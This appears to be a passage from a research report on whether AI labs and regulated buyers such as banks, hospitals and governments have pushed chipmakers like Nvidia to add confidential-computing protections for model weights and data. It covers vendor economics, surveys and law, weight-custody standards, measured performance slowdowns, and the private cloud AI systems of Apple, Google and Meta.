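A vendor that refuses a buyer's request can lose at most that buyer's share of its sales. This gives the buyer leverage only if the vendor believes the buyer would leave, which requires another supplier. OpenAI has AMD as an alternative, and both labs have chips designed by or with Broadcom, Google and Amazon. But the vendor knows that moving a large model to another company's accelerators takes months of engineering, which makes a threat to leave less credible.

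Labs have a harder time using the threat of leaving Nvidia to get better security, because a lab cannot plausibly leave over confidential computing if the alternative accelerator has less of it. The lab can ask AMD to match Nvidia, but it has no rival product to cite when asking Nvidia for more. Competition between chipmakers is therefore more likely to spread existing security features than to produce new ones.

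Scarcity weakens a buyer's position because someone else will take any chips it refuses. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out", as Constellation Research reported, and Nvidia was still short of some supplies in August 2026. Customers paid Nvidia $15.6 billion in advance during the first half of its fiscal year, about twice as much as a year earlier. To secure future production, Nvidia increased its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware. If that supply arrives faster than demand grows, the labs' bargaining position will improve.

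A buyer can also get what it wants by paying more, accepting later delivery or promising to buy only from one vendor. In Ohio, OpenAI offered Nvidia near-exclusivity and received credit support. OpenAI could have asked for a security feature instead, but it can trade exclusivity only once for each site.

Large cloud companies are in a stronger bargaining position than the labs. Nvidia expects them to secure their own land, power and buildings, whereas it says that AI model makers currently lack investment-grade financing. Nvidia also gives some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year to pay. So Nvidia makes concessions to customers it wants to keep even during a shortage, though the concessions it has published have been financial.

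### A vendor's decision in numbers

A chipmaker deciding whether to add a security feature for a lab can compare the profit on extra sales with three costs:

> Net gain = (gross margin × extra sales) − engineering cost − cost of chip area − cost of delay

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. "Extra sales" means the sales the vendor would lose without the feature, after it has sold what it can to other customers.

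The example below applies this to Nvidia. It assumes that Nvidia sells data-centre products for a year at the July 2026 rate and that the feature affects all of them.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue for a year | $356 billion | Four times Nvidia's $89.0 billion quarter |
| Gross margin | 75% | Nvidia's company-wide figure |
| Labs' share of purchases | 30%, or $107 billion | Middle case of the estimate above |
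| Engineering cost | $500 million | Invented |
| Rise in production costs from the extra chip area | 0.5%, or $445 million | Invented |
| Delay | None or one month | Invented |
| Annual cost of waiting for money | 10% | Invented |

The engineering cost is about 7% of what Nvidia spent on research and development in the July quarter. With the cost of chip area, the total is $945 million. At a 75% margin, Nvidia would need extra sales of $1.26 billion, about 1.2% of the labs' purchases, to recover that sum.

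#### The cost of a delay

A month's delay would be expensive for Nvidia because it would receive the profit late, but it would not lose the month's revenue. Customers who still want the chips would buy them later, and some would buy the previous generation while they wait.

Nvidia's data-centre sales bring in about $29.7 billion a month, of which $22.3 billion is gross profit. If a month's sales are delayed and Nvidia can catch up during the following month, receiving that profit a month late costs $185 million at 10% a year. If its factories are already full, each month's sales move back by a month, and the cost for the whole year is twelve times as high, about $2.2 billion.

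| Case | Total cost | Extra sales needed | Share of the labs' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion | 1.2% |
| One month, and Nvidia catches up | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.4% |
| One month, and the whole year's sales slip | $3.2 billion | $4.2 billion | 4.0% |

Treating the delayed month as lost revenue would be an accounting mistake. It would raise the required extra sales to about $31 billion, or 29% of the labs' purchases, and make the feature look impossible to justify.

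Even the slowest case may overstate the cost of a delay at launch. Nvidia kept selling Blackwell while it introduced Vera Rubin, so a one-month delay to a new generation would at first hold back only the new chip's sales.

#### What a shortage does to the result

These figures make the feature look cheap. If the labs would otherwise move just 4% of their purchases to another supplier, Nvidia would gain by building it, even in the slowest case. This assumes Nvidia could not sell the chips the labs turned down to other buyers.

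Suppose the labs refuse to buy $10.7 billion of chips, 10% of their usual purchases. In a shortage, Nvidia might resell nine-tenths of those chips at the same price and lose only $1.1 billion in sales. That is less than the $1.3 billion at which the feature pays for itself without any delay, so the labs' threat could fail. In a glut, Nvidia might resell only half and lose $5.3 billion, enough for the feature to pay for itself even in the slowest case.

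A shortage may also make the extra chip area more expensive. If factory capacity limits how many accelerators Nvidia can make, a larger chip means fewer of them, and each 1% drop in output would cost up to $3.6 billion in annual sales in this example. If memory is the limit instead, the extra area costs much less. Tom's Hardware reports that long-term memory purchases explain most of the latest rise in Nvidia's supply commitments, which suggests that memory is at least one bottleneck.

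The labs could avoid the problem by paying for the feature. A price increase of 1% to 3% on their accelerators would cover its cost in all three cases, and Nvidia would not have to guess whether they were serious about leaving. But each lab has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, because other customers, such as hospitals, could use the same circuit.

The example leaves out some benefits to Nvidia. The company could reuse much of the engineering in later generations, and the feature might also attract banks and governments as customers. Including those sales would make the feature easier to justify but harder to credit to the labs.

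### Whether the labs have enough leverage

One sign of the labs' buying power is what vendors have already given them. AMD offered a tenth of its shares and Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion, both far more than a new security feature costs in the example. Nvidia's insistence on near-exclusivity in Ohio also suggests that it takes the competition for OpenAI's business seriously. Its executives present the labs as a main source of growth, and vendors usually listen most to the customers they expect to grow.

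More labs are buying chips in large quantities than in 2025. If several of them asked for the same feature, Nvidia could spread the feature's cost over more sales. Each lab could copy the same requirement from the SL5 Task Force's draft, so they would not need to bargain together.

However, most labs still deal with the vendor through cloud companies, which are enormous customers. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the five largest cloud companies would spend nearly $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Amazon alone is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. A cloud company can use this purchasing power to back a lab's request, or it can leave the request out and ask for something that more of its tenants want.

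Nvidia is also making itself less dependent on any particular lab. Under a programme started in the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia promises to rent capacity that selected AI clouds cannot sell to other customers, so an AI cloud can buy Nvidia's hardware before finding a lab to use it. These commitments typically last six years and total $36 billion. In August, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. If a lab refuses to buy until Nvidia improves its security, these arrangements help Nvidia find other customers.

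Financial ties between chipmakers and labs could make chipmakers either less or more responsive to the labs' security needs. Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments in July 2026, including stakes in AI model makers, and had committed another $25 billion. A lab that relies on Nvidia's money for its next data centre may hesitate to threaten to leave, and a lab with AMD warrants loses shares if it buys fewer AMD chips. But Nvidia would also lose money as a shareholder if thieves took a lab's model weights, its most valuable property, so it has a reason to protect them even if nobody asks. That incentive is probably weak, because Nvidia earns far more from selling chips than a single theft would cost it as a shareholder.

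The labs' own priorities may be the biggest obstacle. They compete to release better models, and whoever gets the newest chips first has an advantage. Tom's Hardware reports that the large clouds put Vera Rubin into operation in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. A lab that holds out for a new security feature could lose months to a rival that buys the chips without it.

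The labs probably had enough bargaining power to get a modest feature into a future generation of AMD chips, and possibly Nvidia chips, if they had been willing to pay for it or give up something else. The published terms suggest the labs asked for capacity and financing first. The terms are weaker evidence of what the labs asked for in private technical meetings.

### What the contracts hide

A listed US company must publish contracts that are important to its business, but it may black out terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Companies often black out prices, delivery schedules and technical specifications. They could also black out a requirement for encrypted links, since it would matter much more to a security engineer than to a shareholder.

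Many agreements never become public. A letter of intent may appear only as a press release, and a lab without listed shares does not have to file its contracts. When a lab rents chips from a cloud company, the company's order to Nvidia may not mention the lab, and the security terms may be in a separate contract between the lab and the cloud company. Even a complete copy of one contract might therefore not include the lab's security request.

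Nvidia's accounts contain a small hint that customers can pay for custom work. They list "license and development arrangements" among the sources of money the company has received but not yet earned. Nvidia does not name the customers or say what it is developing, and the work may have nothing to do with security. A contract would be much stronger evidence of a lab's influence than the size of any order if it paid Nvidia to develop a particular protection, set a date before the architecture freeze, and included a test for the finished chip.

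## What banks, hospitals and governments have asked for

A chipmaker can recover the cost of a security feature from any customer who would not have bought the chip without it. Besides the AI labs, the obvious customers of this kind are banks, hospitals and government agencies. They want to hide their data from whoever runs the server, and the circuits that do this also hide a developer's model weights. Some have used confidential computing on CPUs for years, but there is little public evidence that they asked for it on accelerators.

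### The customers that vendors named

When Microsoft invited customers to try Nvidia's Ampere prototype on Azure, it quoted three interested organisations in *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI*. They were University College London Hospitals, the engineering company Bosch and the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC). It quoted no AI developer. Bryan Williams, the hospital group's director of research, said his hospitals wanted to test AI programs with outside partners, but concern for patients' privacy was a major obstacle. RBC said it already used Azure's confidential computing, which must have meant the CPU version, because Microsoft was only then opening the GPU version.

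Microsoft published these quotations after Nvidia had built the prototype, so they do not show that any of the three had asked for it. They are better evidence of whom Microsoft expected to buy it. Later launches featured far more technology companies.

| Launch | Organisations quoted | Regulated organisation using the GPUs in production |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, A100 preview | University College London Hospitals, Bosch, RBC | None named |
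| Google Cloud, H100 announcement, April 2024 | Nvidia, Intel, Thales, Edgeless Systems | None named |
| Azure, H100 general availability, September 2024 | OpenAI, F5, ServiceNow, Opaque, Edgeless Systems, Cyborg, RBC | None named |
| Google Cloud, H100 general availability | Super Protocol, Anjuna, Modelyo | None named |

Google's first announcement, *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads* (Lugani and Porter, 2024), quoted only suppliers and partners. Five months later, Microsoft's *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) quoted RBC again. The bank had built confidential computing into Arxis, its platform for analysing combined data without exposing it, but was still looking forward to using the H100 machines. OpenAI had already tested its Whisper speech-recognition models on them.

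Hande also described some of the preview workloads without naming the customers. One was a joint analysis of billions of transactions for a financial institution and its subsidiaries, so at least one financial firm had tried the GPUs. Another involved confidential car designs. When Google's H100 machines became generally available, Young and Lugani's *From clicks to clusters* gave examples from finance and healthcare, but these were about Confidential Space, a Google service whose GPU version was still in preview.

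Requests from governments are even harder to find. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper for Nvidia, mentions the US Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Census Bureau, but as holders of large amounts of data that privacy rules prevented them from using fully, not as customers.

Marketing material doesn't reliably show who uses a product. A bank or an intelligence agency may forbid its suppliers from naming it, while a small security company benefits from being named alongside Microsoft. The unnamed customer whose request started Nvidia's research in about 2019 could have been a bank, an agency or a cloud company.

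### What the surveys measured

The most detailed survey comes from the market-research company IDC. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell the technology, sponsored it. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports answers from 600 IT leaders in July 2025. They were managers or more senior staff in seven countries, at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. All worked weekly on specifying or developing systems for confidential or regulated data, so the results do not describe companies in general.

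After giving a definition of confidential computing, IDC asked which option "best represents your organization's adoption stage of this technology".

| Sector | Respondents | In production | Piloting or testing | Planning within 24 months | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 100 | 37% | 58% | 3% | 2% |
| Healthcare | 100 | 29% | 64% | 5% | 2% |
| Government | 100 | 21% | 73% | 1% | 5% |
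| Other | 300 | 8% | 48% | 34% | 10% |
| All | 600 | 18% | 57% | 19% | 6% |

The sponsor's parent organisation announced in *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* that 75% of organisations "are adopting" the technology, but about three-quarters of that group were only piloting or testing it. A pilot can be a few engineers with a rented machine, and it may never lead to a purchase.

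Production use, which is better evidence of demand, was much more common in regulated sectors. Finance, healthcare and government made up half the sample but nearly four-fifths of the organisations with confidential computing in production. With only 100 respondents per sector, the gap between finance and healthcare could easily be chance, but the gap between finance and the "other" group is too large to be chance.

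Bues gives no separate figures for CPUs and accelerators, so a bank that runs a customer database in a confidential virtual machine counts the same as one that runs a language model on an H100. He describes encryption in use as protecting data "in the CPU and memory", which probably led many respondents to think of ordinary servers. The share in finance using confidential accelerators is therefore at most 37% and may be far lower.

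The answers about priorities give a rough idea of how many respondents wanted protection for AI. In finance, 64% called the security of AI training data a top priority, compared with 61% in healthcare and 23% in government. Only 12% of all respondents said the same about the general security of AI systems, which IDC defined to include model theft. Most of these organisations want to protect their own data and have no valuable model to lose.

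Fortanix, a seller of confidential computing, surveyed 1,000 executives and reported in 2025 that 97% of their companies blocked or restricted generative AI. That suggests widespread worry about data, but a company can restrict AI with a written policy or a web filter, so the figure does not measure demand for secure chips.

### What the law requires

A law that obliged banks to use confidential accelerators would give Nvidia a guaranteed market. The closest existing law is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which requires financial firms to protect data "at rest, in use or in transit".

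The details are in a technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Under Article 6, a bank would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It classifies its data and assesses the risks to its computer systems.
2. It writes an encryption policy on that basis. The policy must cover encryption of data at rest and in transit, and encryption of data in use "where necessary".
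3. If encryption in use is necessary but not possible, the bank processes the data in a "separated and protected environment" or takes equivalent measures.

The standard's introduction is even more lenient, allowing other security measures where encryption in use is "too complex", not only where it is impossible. A TEE would be a convenient way for a bank to comply, but the standard does not mention TEEs or accelerators and requires neither.

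In December 2025, a software supplier asked European regulators whether DORA requires encryption of data in memory. EIOPA, the EU insurance and pensions authority, rejected the question because Article 6 already specified the answer (question *3476*, 2025). The supplier still had to work out for itself what "where necessary" meant for its product.

#### What German banks and insurers wanted instead

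Germany's financial industry asked for more time and more alternatives. The German Banking Industry Committee and German Insurance Association's *Position paper on the implementation of DORA's Encryption in Use requirement* (2025) said the technology was "still in its infancy". It described memory attacks as unrealistic in practice because an attacker would first have to get past several other defences. It also asked regulators to accept existing measures as equivalent, including hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that banks use to guard payment keys.

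The associations saw confidential computing as a possible medium-term solution. They complained that few platforms supported it, that banks had little experience with it, and that it shifted trust from the cloud company to the chipmaker. They did not ask chipmakers to add anything.

They also said that encrypting data in use was not yet technically feasible for generative AI. That was too pessimistic if a TEE counts, since Azure had been selling confidential H100 machines for ten months, including in western Europe. But their argument was about models that compute directly on encrypted data, which a TEE does not require. The paper does not mention GPUs, so the associations put hardly any pressure on Nvidia.

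This contrasts with IDC's claim that DORA is driving adoption. Bues reports that 77% of respondents were more likely to consider confidential computing because of DORA, but 52% were only "a little more likely". The figures cover all 600 respondents, of whom only 165 were in France or Germany, the two EU countries in the sample, and only 100 worked in financial services. In the government group, 40% called DORA compliance a top priority, although the law is for financial firms. Many respondents were probably expressing general approval of data protection.

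#### Health data, personal data and sovereignty

Other laws say less about data in use.

| Rule | What it asks for | Explicit duty to use a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's technical standard | Encryption in use where necessary, or an alternative if it is not possible | No |
| The EU's general data protection law (GDPR), Article 32 | "Appropriate" measures, including for the confidentiality of processing systems | No |
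| US health-data security rule (HIPAA), current version | Encryption, or another measure if encryption is not reasonable | No |
| HIPAA, proposed update | Mandatory encryption at rest and in transit | No |

The GDPR does not name confidential computing, as the software company Canonical explains in *Confidential computing and the new regulatory focus on data in use*. *HIPAA Encryption Requirements 2026*, by the compliance company Medcurity, describes both the current HIPAA requirements and the proposed update. The US government has moved its target for final action on the update from May 2026 to July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

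These laws still give buyers a reason to prefer secure hardware. After a breach, a hospital with attested machines can more easily argue that its security measures were appropriate. Nertney cited GDPR, HIPAA and a US financial privacy law as obstacles that Nvidia's customers faced. But a buyer who only prefers secure hardware can compare prices and decide that a locked server room is enough, so a preference is much less useful than a requirement to a chipmaker planning a product.

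Governments also care about sovereignty, meaning control over which country's companies and courts can reach their data. In the IDC survey, 75% of government respondents called sovereignty a top priority, and 81% said the same about keeping workloads private from cloud providers. A TEE can help with both, and so can moving data out of the public cloud. In an earlier IDC survey of government buyers, 34% had moved data out in the previous year, and a third of those gave privacy and regulation as the main reasons.

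A government could create a firm requirement by refusing to buy AI services that run on unprotected accelerators, much as IAPS proposed. Classified contracts may already contain such terms, but secret terms would help only the vendors that received them.

The dates also make it less likely that law prompted the first products. Nvidia launched Hopper nine months before the EU adopted DORA, and it announced Blackwell five days after the Commission adopted the technical standard. Nvidia could have followed earlier drafts or expected stricter rules, but it could not have been responding to an existing legal duty, because the German associations say that neither European nor German law explicitly required encryption in use before DORA.

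### How these buyers compare with the labs

Regulated organisations and AI developers would use many of the same circuits, but they are very different customers.

| | Banks, hospitals and governments | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on accelerators | Unknown and spread over many organisations | About 12% to 47% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, on the assumptions used earlier |
| Patience | High, as German firms wanted a gradual introduction | Low, as each wants the newest chips before its rivals |
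| Tolerance of slower computing | Probably higher | Low, as OpenAI buys mainly on performance per dollar |
| Accelerators per job | One in the first H100 products | Up to a whole rack for the largest models |
| Clarity about the chip | Describe what should happen to data | Name chip features, without a full specification |

The evidence on speed comes from an IDC survey, in which 21% of respondents cited slower computing as a challenge, while 84% cited the difficulty of checking attestations and 75% a lack of skilled staff. Many respondents probably had CPUs in mind and might complain more about a slow language model. Still, a customer that currently cannot use its data may accept a slower chip more readily than a lab that buys hundreds of thousands of chips.

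The features each group needs depend partly on how many accelerators a job uses. Hande recommended Azure's confidential H100 machines for small and medium-sized models, and Azure and Google Cloud both offered confidential H100 machines with a single GPU. One GPU is enough for a hospital that transcribes consultations or a bank that screens payments. Neither needs encrypted links between GPUs until it wants a model too large for one chip. Demand from regulated customers is therefore a more convincing explanation for the H100's confidential mode than for Vera Rubin's protection of 72 GPUs at once.

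The AI labs' requests are slightly clearer. OpenAI asked for encrypted weights and a separate identity for each GPU, whereas University College London Hospitals wanted to share data without exposing patients. An engineer can work from either request, but the hospital's leaves almost every decision about the chip to the vendor.

### Can many small buyers justify a feature?

Enough banks together can make a security feature worthwhile for a chipmaker, even if no single bank is an important customer. In the earlier Nvidia example, a feature that caused no delay broke even at $1.26 billion of extra sales. 252 organisations would reach that total if each bought an extra $5 million of chips.

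A vendor might also prefer many small buyers to one large lab because their combined demand can be more predictable. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 30% chance of buying $4.2 million of accelerators if the chips offer confidential computing, and would buy none otherwise. The expected total is $1.26 billion. If the organisations decide independently, the actual total will fall within about 10% of that figure 95% of the time. A single lab with a 30% chance of placing a $4.2 billion order has the same expected spending, but a 70% chance of buying nothing.

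Banks' decisions are linked because they follow the same regulators, hire the same consultants and read the same guidance. If European regulators accepted hardware security modules as an equivalent measure, hundreds of likely buyers could decide against buying at the same time. One strict ruling could also lead them all to buy.

The calculation should also count only sales that Nvidia would not otherwise have made, which excludes a hospital that would have bought ordinary GPUs anyway. IDC did not ask respondents whether they would otherwise have gone without the hardware. If a shortage let Nvidia sell nine-tenths of the chips to other customers, it would need $12.6 billion of demand from regulated customers to get the same benefit. Nvidia designed Hopper before the current AI boom, when a new group of customers was probably worth more to it.

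Small buyers also need someone to represent them to chipmakers. A hospital cannot send engineers to Nvidia for three years, but Microsoft did, and it could sell the result to every hospital on Azure. In the IDC survey, 71% of respondents chose the public cloud for confidential computing. The cloud company combines its customers' needs into one large order and adds the technical detail they leave out. This is the most plausible way that banks and hospitals influenced Hopper, and it could have happened without an AI lab. It also makes their influence impossible to separate from Microsoft's.

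### Proprietary models on the customer's own machines

AI labs and regulated buyers both want chip security when a customer wants to run a leading model on hardware it controls. The customer wants to keep its data from the developer, and the developer wants the customer to be able to run the weights but not copy them.

Customers have become more anxious about their data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a September 2026 report by The Information that some large companies limit which models their staff may use. A change in June had allowed Anthropic to retain customers' data from its Fable model, which Anthropic said it needed to do to detect misuse. Some customers now consider it vital to have zero data retention or air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks. Neither requires a confidential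 chip, but a developer that sends its weights to an air-gapped server can no longer see what happens to them.

Nvidia proposed a technical solution in its 2026 reference architecture, *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. Nvidia identified three sources of distrust: the developer fears for its weights, the customer fears for its data, and the operator cannot be sure that the model's software is harmless.

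The architecture puts each workload in its own small virtual machine, protected by the CPU and a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. As in Anthropic's system, the key to the weights arrives only after attestation. The operator's administrators can start and stop the workload but cannot read its memory.

This protection, as Nvidia defines it, does not stop an operator from refusing to run the model or attackers from exploiting flaws in the application. Developers must also secure network connections and storage themselves. An air-gapped customer would need a key service inside its own network, where the developer has less control over it.

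Google has taken a similar approach with Gemini, announcing in April 2025 that customers would be able to run the models in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, on Nvidia Blackwell servers with confidential computing. Google's own TPUs still lacked confidential computing six months later, which may be one reason it chose Nvidia's chips. Another may be that its customers could already buy the servers. Google's wish to sell a protected model gave Nvidia another market for a chip it had already designed.

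#### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company Opaque released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets developers set the conditions for decrypting their weights on someone else's hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes Opaque's Imran Siddique as saying the standard "protects the model from the customer".

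The key exchange resembles the earlier ones, but the developer first signs the conditions that a machine must meet. The protected workload must also answer a single-use challenge from a key broker, so an attacker cannot reuse an old attestation, and the broker checks whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked.

The developer can later withdraw access if the conditions change. This presumably takes effect when the workload next requests a key, since a model that is already running doesn't need another one.

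Opaque says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is a much weaker test because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the accompanying test suite cover only the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so a developer can pass them all without owning a confidential GPU. The developer has to run a separate test on a customer's machine to find out whether that machine is safe.

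A successful hardware test would not rule out a stolen identity either. If an attacker has extracted a genuine chip's secret key, the broker cannot tell the attacker's signatures from the chip's. Help Net Security notes that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing chips.

These attacks are more worrying on the customer's premises than in a cloud data centre, because the customer can keep the machine in a locked room and work on it for months. Nvidia's threat model excludes the sophisticated attacks, and a software standard cannot add tamper protection to a chip. A bank has little reason to pay for protection that keeps it from tampering with its own machine, so the developer has to ask for it.

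An AI developer may have more bargaining power as a supplier of models than as a buyer of chips. OpenAI has a right to withhold its models from risky environments. If it used that right to keep them off accelerators without tamper protection, banks and governments that wanted the models would have to ask chipmakers for that protection themselves, which could give OpenAI influence over the design of chips it never buys or rents.

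## What the protection costs in speed, and which AI companies use it

Nvidia's customers choose whether to turn confidential computing on, so their use of it is evidence of demand. The main reason to leave it off is that it slows the server. A well-configured Blackwell server now loses a few per cent of its speed, but one with unmodified software can lose more than a third. Apple, Google and Meta already process users' data in TEEs, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about developing such systems than about running them.

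### Measured slowdowns

Nvidia claims that confidential computing on Blackwell reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. It tested the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with 4 to 256 requests running at once. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, so the 98% figure is close to the best result, and the worst was 92.5%. Nvidia used serving software with recent changes for confidential mode, so a customer with an older version may lose more speed.

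Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran each workload with and without protection on the same server of eight B200s. The 229-billion-parameter model MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3% of its speed with protection on when it ran on eight GPUs, and 1.5% on four. A much smaller model on one GPU lost 34% to 39% with an unmodified version of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. With a patched version, another model on one GPU lost under 1%.

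Results also vary widely in *The Serialized Bridge* by Yin and Wang (2026), who work for Phala, a confidential-AI startup. In their main tests, a B300 lost between 1.1% and 27.6% of its throughput. In separate tests on one GPU, one model slowed by a factor of up to 2.42. The smallest loss came from a test with only about one request per second, which left the server enough spare time to hide the delay. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

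Tests of Hopper GPUs gave similar results. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found speed losses below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for large models. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré tested an H100 on Azure and found that a small model lost far more speed than a larger one. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for confidential inference, and its tests also include the slowdown from the system's own encryption and checks.

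| Test | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests | 34% to 39% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Gemma-4-26B | Continuous text generation | 27.6% |
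| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | Models with 3 and 32 billion parameters | Average over batches of 1 to 128 | 22% and 0.3% |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | Llama-3 8B | Batches of up to 64 | 3.8% (median) |

### Where the time goes

The protection barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the delay arises between the CPU and the GPU, and Nvidia attributes it to slower work submission and lower bandwidth.

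Submission is slower because the CPU has to encrypt every instruction it sends. Asad and Grunseid found that the time per submission rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. They tested vLLM, another popular serving program, with eight requests in the batch. At each step, the model added a token to every answer, which took about 185 submissions from the CPU. The slower submissions added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds.

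This delay slows large batches proportionally less because it is the same however many users a step serves. If a larger batch needed 15 milliseconds of ordinary work per step, the extra 2.28 milliseconds would lengthen the step by 15% instead of 50%. Software can remove most of the delay by recording the whole sequence of operations and submitting it at once. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, this method reduced the time per step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

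Confidential mode reduces bandwidth between the CPU and GPU because data has to pass through an encrypted buffer. On the B300, Yin and Wang saw the rate from CPU to GPU drop from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. This matters little while the weights stay on the GPU, but it delays loading a model or restoring a user's earlier conversation from the CPU's memory. In one test of restoring a conversation, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode with standard software and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for that mode.

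Confidential mode also prevents copying and computing from overlapping. Serving software normally reads out one token while the GPU starts on the next, but in confidential mode the next token has to wait for the protected copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid attribute their 34% to 39% loss in speed to this. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single vLLM setting.

The two teams disagree about how much of the slowdown comes from slower submission. Yin and Wang attribute nearly all of the slowdown in their main vLLM test to small copies and rule out slower submission as a cause. They used a different model and GPU from Asad and Grunseid, so each team may be right about its own setup.

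#### When larger batches do not help

Larger batches do not reduce the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption slows joint operations across GPUs by about 10%, and larger batches send more data. On eight B200s, the total slowdown rose from zero with up to eight requests to 5.4% with 64 or more. In Nvidia's tests with short prompts, the slowdown was 2.0% with four requests, 7.5% with 128 and 4.6% with 256.

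Results on Hopper also conflict. Biderman and colleagues report that speed losses on the H100 grew considerably at batches of 32 and above, whereas *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that losses on the H200 shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss. A buyer cannot predict the loss from batch size alone and has to test its own workload.

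The slowdown also depends on the length of the answers. Reading a prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs, while each step of writing the answer requires much less. In one series of tests by Asad and Grunseid, the slowdown fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Training, which involves heavy traffic throughout, took about 10% to 13% longer on eight GPUs with the protection on. One training run in a more compact number format took 24% longer.

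Faster chips can lose a larger share of their speed to the protection. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, because the B300 finished its calculations sooner but still had to wait for the CPU. The TDISP standard would shrink this delay by letting a GPU exchange data directly with protected CPU memory, but it needs support in both the hardware and the drivers.

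### What a few per cent means in chips

Suppose a lab needs the output of 100,000 unprotected B300s. With Nvidia's worst measured loss of 7.5%, each protected chip does 92.5% as much work:

> 100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.075) = 108,108 chips

If the protection slowed its GPUs by 7.5%, a lab would need 8,108 more to match the output of 100,000 unprotected ones. At the 1,100-watt limit in Nvidia's test, those additional GPUs alone could draw 8.9 megawatts. With the smallest loss in that test, 1.0%, the lab would need only 1,010 more. With the 38.9% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on unmodified software, it would need about 63,700 more, which no lab short of accelerators would accept.

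The slowdown can cost a lab more than adding the feature to the chip. In the earlier example, a price increase of 1% to 3% on the labs' accelerators covered Nvidia's costs, but a 7.5% loss of speed means the lab has to buy 8.1% more chips to do the same work. A lab that buys on performance per dollar therefore has good reason to ask Nvidia for faster confidential computing before it asks for new protections. Much of the speedup can come from software changes, which Nvidia and the developers of serving programs are already making.

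### The systems that Apple, Google and Meta run

Three large technology companies have accepted this slowdown in services for the public. Each service sends a user's request to a TEE in a data centre because the user's phone or computer can't run a large enough model.

| System | Introduced | Hardware | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | June 2024 | Apple's own chips, and more recently Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs at Google Cloud | Apple cannot read requests and does not keep them after answering |
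| Meta's Private Processing, for WhatsApp | 2025 | Confidential virtual machines | Neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read the messages |
| Google's Private AI Compute | November 2025 | AMD CPUs with encrypted memory, and Google's TPUs | Google cannot read requests and does not keep them after answering |

Users cannot check all of these guarantees for themselves. Apple publishes the software images its servers run, but outsiders cannot rebuild them completely from source code. Google has published neither the programs nor their source code, although it has released a summary of an outside audit. *OpenPcc* also objects that Apple and Google each run the service and vouch for its hardware, so a user who distrusts the company gains less than they would from a separate chipmaker's attestation.

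Trail of Bits, a security company that audited Meta's system, found that outsiders could not confirm which source code the running programs were built from. It also described how an attacker with physical access could extract a key and reuse an old attestation. Meta has since fixed that flaw.

Google's use of TPUs seems to contradict its representative's statement in October 2025 that TPUs did not support confidential computing. Both can be true if the protected AMD processor controls access to the TPU, which would be a form of the bridging that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. In that case, Google launched the service without waiting for a new security feature on the TPU.

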